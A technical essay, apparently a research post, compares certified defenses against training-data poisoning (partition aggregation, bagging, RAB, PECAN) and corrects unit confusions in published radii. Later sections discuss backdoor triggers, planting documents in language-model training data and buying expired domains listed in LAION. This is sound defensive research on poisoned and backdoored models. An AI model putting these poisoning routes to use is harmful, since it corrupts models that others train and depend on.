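| Certified accuracy, 318 modifications | below 50% | 68.11% | 61.46% |
| Certified accuracy, 509 insertions | 50% | only nearly unanimous votes | 0% |

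The ranking in the footnote is therefore reversed for modifications. Bagging's median is at least 318 modified images with either subsample size, while DPA's is 254. With subsamples of 80, bagging's accuracy without an attack is almost the same as DPA's.

For insertions, DPA is ahead of bagging at DPA's median. With subsamples of 100, the insertion formula would limit bagging to 60,000 × (2^0.01 − 1), or 417 insertions, even if all possible classifiers agreed. If 1,000 sampled classifiers agree, the allowance for sampling error lowers this to about 406. With subsamples of 80, the corresponding limits are 522 and about 508.

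The experiments differ in more than the defense. Levine and Feizi used the Network-in-Network architecture, while the rerun followed Jia and colleagues in using a small example network from the Keras software library. The rerun also restricted pixels to a small set of values. DPA's certificates are exact, whereas bagging's hold with 99.9% confidence. These differences probably don't explain why DPA is ahead in one row of the table and behind in another, since each method's votes are the same in every row.

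The published CIFAR-10 results don't show whether DPA or bagging has the higher median against modifications. DPA's median covers four modified images. Bagging's median is below ten in Wang, Levine and Feizi's comparison, but it could be above or below four.

### Comparing classifiers trained on equally many images

DPA's lead on insertions also depends on how many images each base classifier sees. With Jia and colleagues' default subsamples of 30 images, bagging could in principle certify up to 1,402 insertions on MNIST. A fairer comparison of the voting schemes would give every base classifier the same number of images.

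In an appendix, Levine and Feizi compare two ways of distributing labels among classifiers to defend against label flips. Their example has 60,000 training images, 50 labels per classifier and 200 flipped labels. If each classifier receives a random sample, 15.4% of classifiers have at least one flipped label. If the defender splits the labels into 1,200 disjoint parts, at most 16.7% do. In both schemes, the winning class needs a lead of twice the share of affected classifiers, so the two are almost equally strong against label flips.

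The same settings give different numbers for other kinds of change. The next table shows the results of the bagging formulas and the DPA vote count for 200 changes of each kind, with 50 images per classifier. Smaller numbers are better because a prediction can then withstand the attack with a narrower lead.

| 200 changes of this kind | Lead needed under bagging | Lead needed under DPA |
|---|---|---|
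| Label flips | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Insertions | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Arbitrary modifications | 30.8% | 66.7% |

A modification can affect two of DPA's parts, where an insertion or deletion affects only one. A label flip also affects only one, because the hash that assigns images to parts ignores labels. Bagging has an advantage over DPA against insertions as well. Under DPA, an attacker can aim each inserted image at a part whose classifier votes for the winner. The attacker can't choose which votes to displace under bagging, because the subsamples that contain no inserted image are still a representative sample of the original subsamples.

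However, the figures in the bagging column hold only if the defender knows the label probabilities exactly. If 600 of 1,000 sampled classifiers vote for one class and 200 for the next, the observed lead is 40 percentage points. Jia and colleagues' correction for sampling error across 10,000 test images reduces the guaranteed lead to less than 25 points, which is enough to certify against 200 insertions but not 200 modifications. Levine and Feizi give this loss as a reason to prefer a fixed partition, because training enough classifiers to make it small takes a lot of computation.

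Which method is stronger depends on the kind of change, the number of images per classifier and the number of classifiers the defender can train.

### Phrases, ticks and shared axes

Sometimes the slip is a single phrase. Levine and Feizi explain that a distorted image or a flipped label adds two to the symmetric difference. But their introduction describes at least half of the traffic-sign images as robust to "176 label flips, or 20 general poisoning attacks", without giving a unit for the second figure. It means 20 insertions or deletions, and so only ten arbitrary modifications, but a reader could easily take it to mean 20 poisoned images of any kind.

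The main table in "Deep Partition Aggregation" lists the medians for DPA and for SS-DPA, the version for label flips, in one column headed "Median Certified Robustness". The caption gives the unit for each method, so the table is correct. But if somebody copies the column without the caption, the units are lost, and the CIFAR-10 values of 9 for DPA and 392 for SS-DPA look like scores on the same test.

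Levine and Feizi also describe the largest certificate reported for RAB, the defense that adds noise to every training image, as "2 pixels". RAB's certificate is measured as a Euclidean length over the whole training set, not as a number of pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 2 covers changing four pixels from black to white, or changing every pixel of every image by a tiny amount. They are still right that the certificate covers only very small distortions.

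In their paper on run-off elections, Rezaei and colleagues write that the adversary "may insert, delete, or modify any images". This is true but omits that their theorem counts a modification as two changes. In the same passage, they say their method improves on earlier work, which includes both partition aggregation and bagging. Partition aggregation uses the same distance as their method, so its radii can be compared directly with theirs. Bagging's radii must be converted first, unless the attacker only inserts or only deletes images.

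Wang and Feizi correctly define the symmetric difference as the smallest number of insertions and removals. Later they say that DPA with k parts can be certifiably robust to at most k/2 poisoned samples, and they compare this limit with attacks that add a patch to existing images and relabel them. Each of those modifications counts as a removal and an insertion, so the limit is k/4 images if the hash takes the patch into account. With 16 parts, the limit is four images instead of eight. The attacks altered at least 32 images, so this doesn't affect Wang and Feizi's conclusion that DPA can help beyond its certificate.

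*Enhancing the Antidote*, in which Liu and colleagues certify privately trained models, is a more consequential case. One table has columns for modification and for addition or deletion, with ticks in each for both bagging and the new method. Ticks can't show that the same radius covers half as many modifications under one method as under another. The table also puts DPA in the same row as bagging, although the two use different distances.

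The paper's graphs then plot all the methods against one axis, labeled as the symmetric difference. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format as MNIST, Liu and colleagues report a median radius 56% larger than bagging's and a maximum 130% larger. If the bagging radii are edit counts, as in Jia and colleagues' theorem, the comparison changes as follows:

| Liu and colleagues' radius relative to bagging's | As plotted | For arbitrary modifications |
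|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.56 times | 0.78 times |
| Maximum | 2.30 times | 1.15 times |

The new method would then be worse than bagging for modifications in the median. Even a comparison for insertions would need care, because bagging's insertion radius is larger than its edit-count radius, by a factor that depends on the vote. The claim in the abstract, that the guarantees are more than twice as large as earlier ones, would hold at most for insertions and deletions. (The mistake that Saxena and colleagues found in the proof is a separate problem, and it affects the radii in any unit.)

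The word "modification" has more than one meaning. In *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) certifies that the prediction of a model that outputs a number instead of a class stays below a chosen threshold. The prediction is the median of several values. Suppose four of five values are below the threshold. If the attacker swaps one of those four for an enormous value, three of five are still below it, and so is the median. If the attacker instead inserts two enormous values, four of seven are below it, and the median still is too. A second swap or a third insertion could push the median over the threshold.

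The guarantee therefore covers one swap or two insertions, and Hammoudeh treats the two cases separately. But in a figure caption, "modifications" also includes insertions and deletions. A reader used to "modification" meaning the replacement of one point with another could read "two modifications" as two swaps, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Hammoudeh's work also shows why a certificate has to specify which collection the attacker changes, the training data or the values taken from it. Suppose the five values come from the five training points nearest to the test input. If the attacker inserts a closer point, it replaces one of the five, so an insertion into the training data swaps one value for another. If the model instead uses every training point within a fixed distance, a point inserted within that distance adds a value without removing any. An insertion radius for the values therefore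 applies directly to inserted training points in the second model but not in the first.

### When the attacker also changes the test input

Two of these papers appear to disagree about whether DPA works against backdoor attacks, which also add a trigger to the test input. Wang and Feizi say that aggregation defenses protect against these attacks, as long as the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. The PECAN paper says that defenses such as DPA can't handle backdoors and were broken by two known attacks.

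The disagreement disappears once it is clear what each distance measures. A DPA certificate covers changes to the training set, with the test input held fixed. If that input contains the trigger, the certificate proves that a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer to it. This helps if the clean model ignores the trigger, but if the trigger alone fools that model, the certified answer is wrong.

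Wang and Feizi's assumption is plausible for a small black square in the corner of a photograph. It is more doubtful for XBA, the malware-detector attack that the PECAN paper uses as a test. XBA builds its trigger from the features that matter most to the detector, so changing them may affect even a cleanly trained model.

PECAN's guarantee covers the change from the original input to the triggered one, provided the trigger is no larger than the defender assumes. DPA's guarantee does not cover that change, so a DPA radius of 10 and a PECAN radius of 10 give different protection against a backdoor, even though they allow the same changes to the training data.

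### Matching the distance to the attacker's access

A defender usually knows more about who could change the data than about what an attacker would do with it. The appropriate distance depends on who has that access. The table covers an annotator who supplies labels, a publisher who can add documents to a collection, and someone who controls the content at a web address already on a dataset's list.

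| Access | Possible changes | Certificates that apply | Certificates that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying labels | Label flips | Label-flip, edit-count and symmetric-difference certificates, and replacement certificates that allow new labels | RAB and other certificates that protect only features |
| Publishing new documents | Insertions | Edit-count and symmetric-difference certificates | Label-flip and replacement certificates |
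| Controlling a listed address | New content in an existing entry, or a missing entry | Edit-count and symmetric-difference certificates. Replacement certificates too, if they allow any new content and no entry goes missing | Label-flip certificates and those that allow only small changes |

An annotator is the easiest case. If the annotator cannot change the features, a label-flip certificate is valid and likely to give the largest radius. It stops being valid if the annotation software also lets annotators crop images or discard unclear ones.

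In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a publisher who adds 250 poisoned documents to the training data. A certificate for replacements or label flips doesn't cover added documents, even if the certified radius is in the thousands.

Suppose a defender wants to prove that up to 250 planted documents didn't affect a prediction, and the winning answer leads by 80 percentage points on the data the defender holds. The guarantee limits how much of the data each model can use:

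| What the attacker could have done to 250 documents | DPA: share of the data per model | Bagging: share of the data per model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted them | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| Modified them | 0.08% | 0.20% |

The DPA figures come from the number of parts needed, which is 625 for insertions and 1,250 for modifications. The bagging figures again assume the label probabilities are known exactly. In the first row, they use the deletion certificate because the vote comes from the held data. If the defender can rule out edits to existing documents, each bagged model can train on about three times as much text.

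These guarantees apply to single predictions, which for generated text means single tokens. Insertions also have to be counted by document at every step. If the software splits documents into passages and then assigns the passages to parts, one long planted document can reach many parts, and 250 documents may amount to thousands of insertions.

The defender could also assign all documents from one publisher to the same part. An attacker who plants 250 documents on a single website can then change only one vote. This works only if it is hard to impersonate a publisher or create a new one. If anyone can open 250 accounts, grouping by publisher offers no more protection than assigning each document separately.

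The third kind of access exists because many web-scale image datasets are lists of image addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that domain names on these lists expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users download from it. For $60, they could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

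When this attacker changes images, the captions and the number of entries stay the same, so a replacement certificate that allows any new content fits. But the attacker can also remove an entry by making its address return nothing. For the certificate to cover that case, the defender would have to keep an empty place for each missing image.

The assignment rule matters greatly at this scale. For 40,000 altered images, even a unanimous vote would need:

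- about 160,000 parts of 2,500 images each, if a hash of the content assigns images to parts
- about 80,000 parts of 5,000 images each, if the address does.

Neither is practical for a model that needs millions of images. But if the defender assigns images to parts by domain name, an attacker who buys ten domains can change at most ten votes, however many images those domains host. The parts would vary more in size, since some domains host far more images than others, and the defender would have to treat a large image-hosting site as a single unit.

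Checksums can also reduce the attacker's options. If the list includes a cryptographic checksum for each image, the download software can discard any image that has changed since the list was made. An attacker who gains control later can remove images but not replace them, so a defender who starts from the held data needs only a certificate for insertions. In the earlier bagging example with 60,000 images, this raises the radius from 305 to 353. Under DPA with a content hash, it also halves the number of partitions the attacker can affect with each image. But the software also discards images that changed for harmless reasons, such as the website resizing them.

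Attackers can have more than one kind of access. A website owner, for example, can add pages and edit old ones. The certificate then has to cover both kinds of change made together. A guarantee for 100 insertions and another for 100 label flips don't imply that a prediction stays the same under 100 of each.

### What to state with a certified radius

Five pieces of information would have prevented the misreadings above:

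1. Which changes the attacker may make. This includes any limit on how far features can move, and whether the test input can change as well.
2. The unit of the radius, such as symmetric difference, edit count, replacements or label flips, and whether a single "point" is an image, a document or everything from one source. A percentage needs the underlying count beside it.
3. How much each kind of change counts. "Covers modifications" is not enough if one modification uses up two units.
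4. What assigns a point to a base classifier. For partition aggregation, this determines the cost of a modification. The rule doesn't have to be secret, although Zhang and colleagues describe DPA's as "a secret hash function" in the BagFlip paper.
5. Whether the vote comes from clean data or from data that may already be poisoned.

When limits on the number of points and on the distance interact, as in Rose and Oprea's robustness region, a single radius can't convey both limits, so the report should give several combinations of them.

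A full statement of DPA's best median on MNIST would be: "With 3,000 parts assigned by the sum of pixel values, half of the test images are classified correctly and certified, each separately, against any attack on the clean training set in which insertions + deletions + label flips + 2 × other modifications total at most 509." Someone who trains on data that may already be poisoned can count on half of the test images being certified against the attack that took place only if its size, counted the same way, is at most 254, which is 127 images if the attacker modified them arbitrarily.
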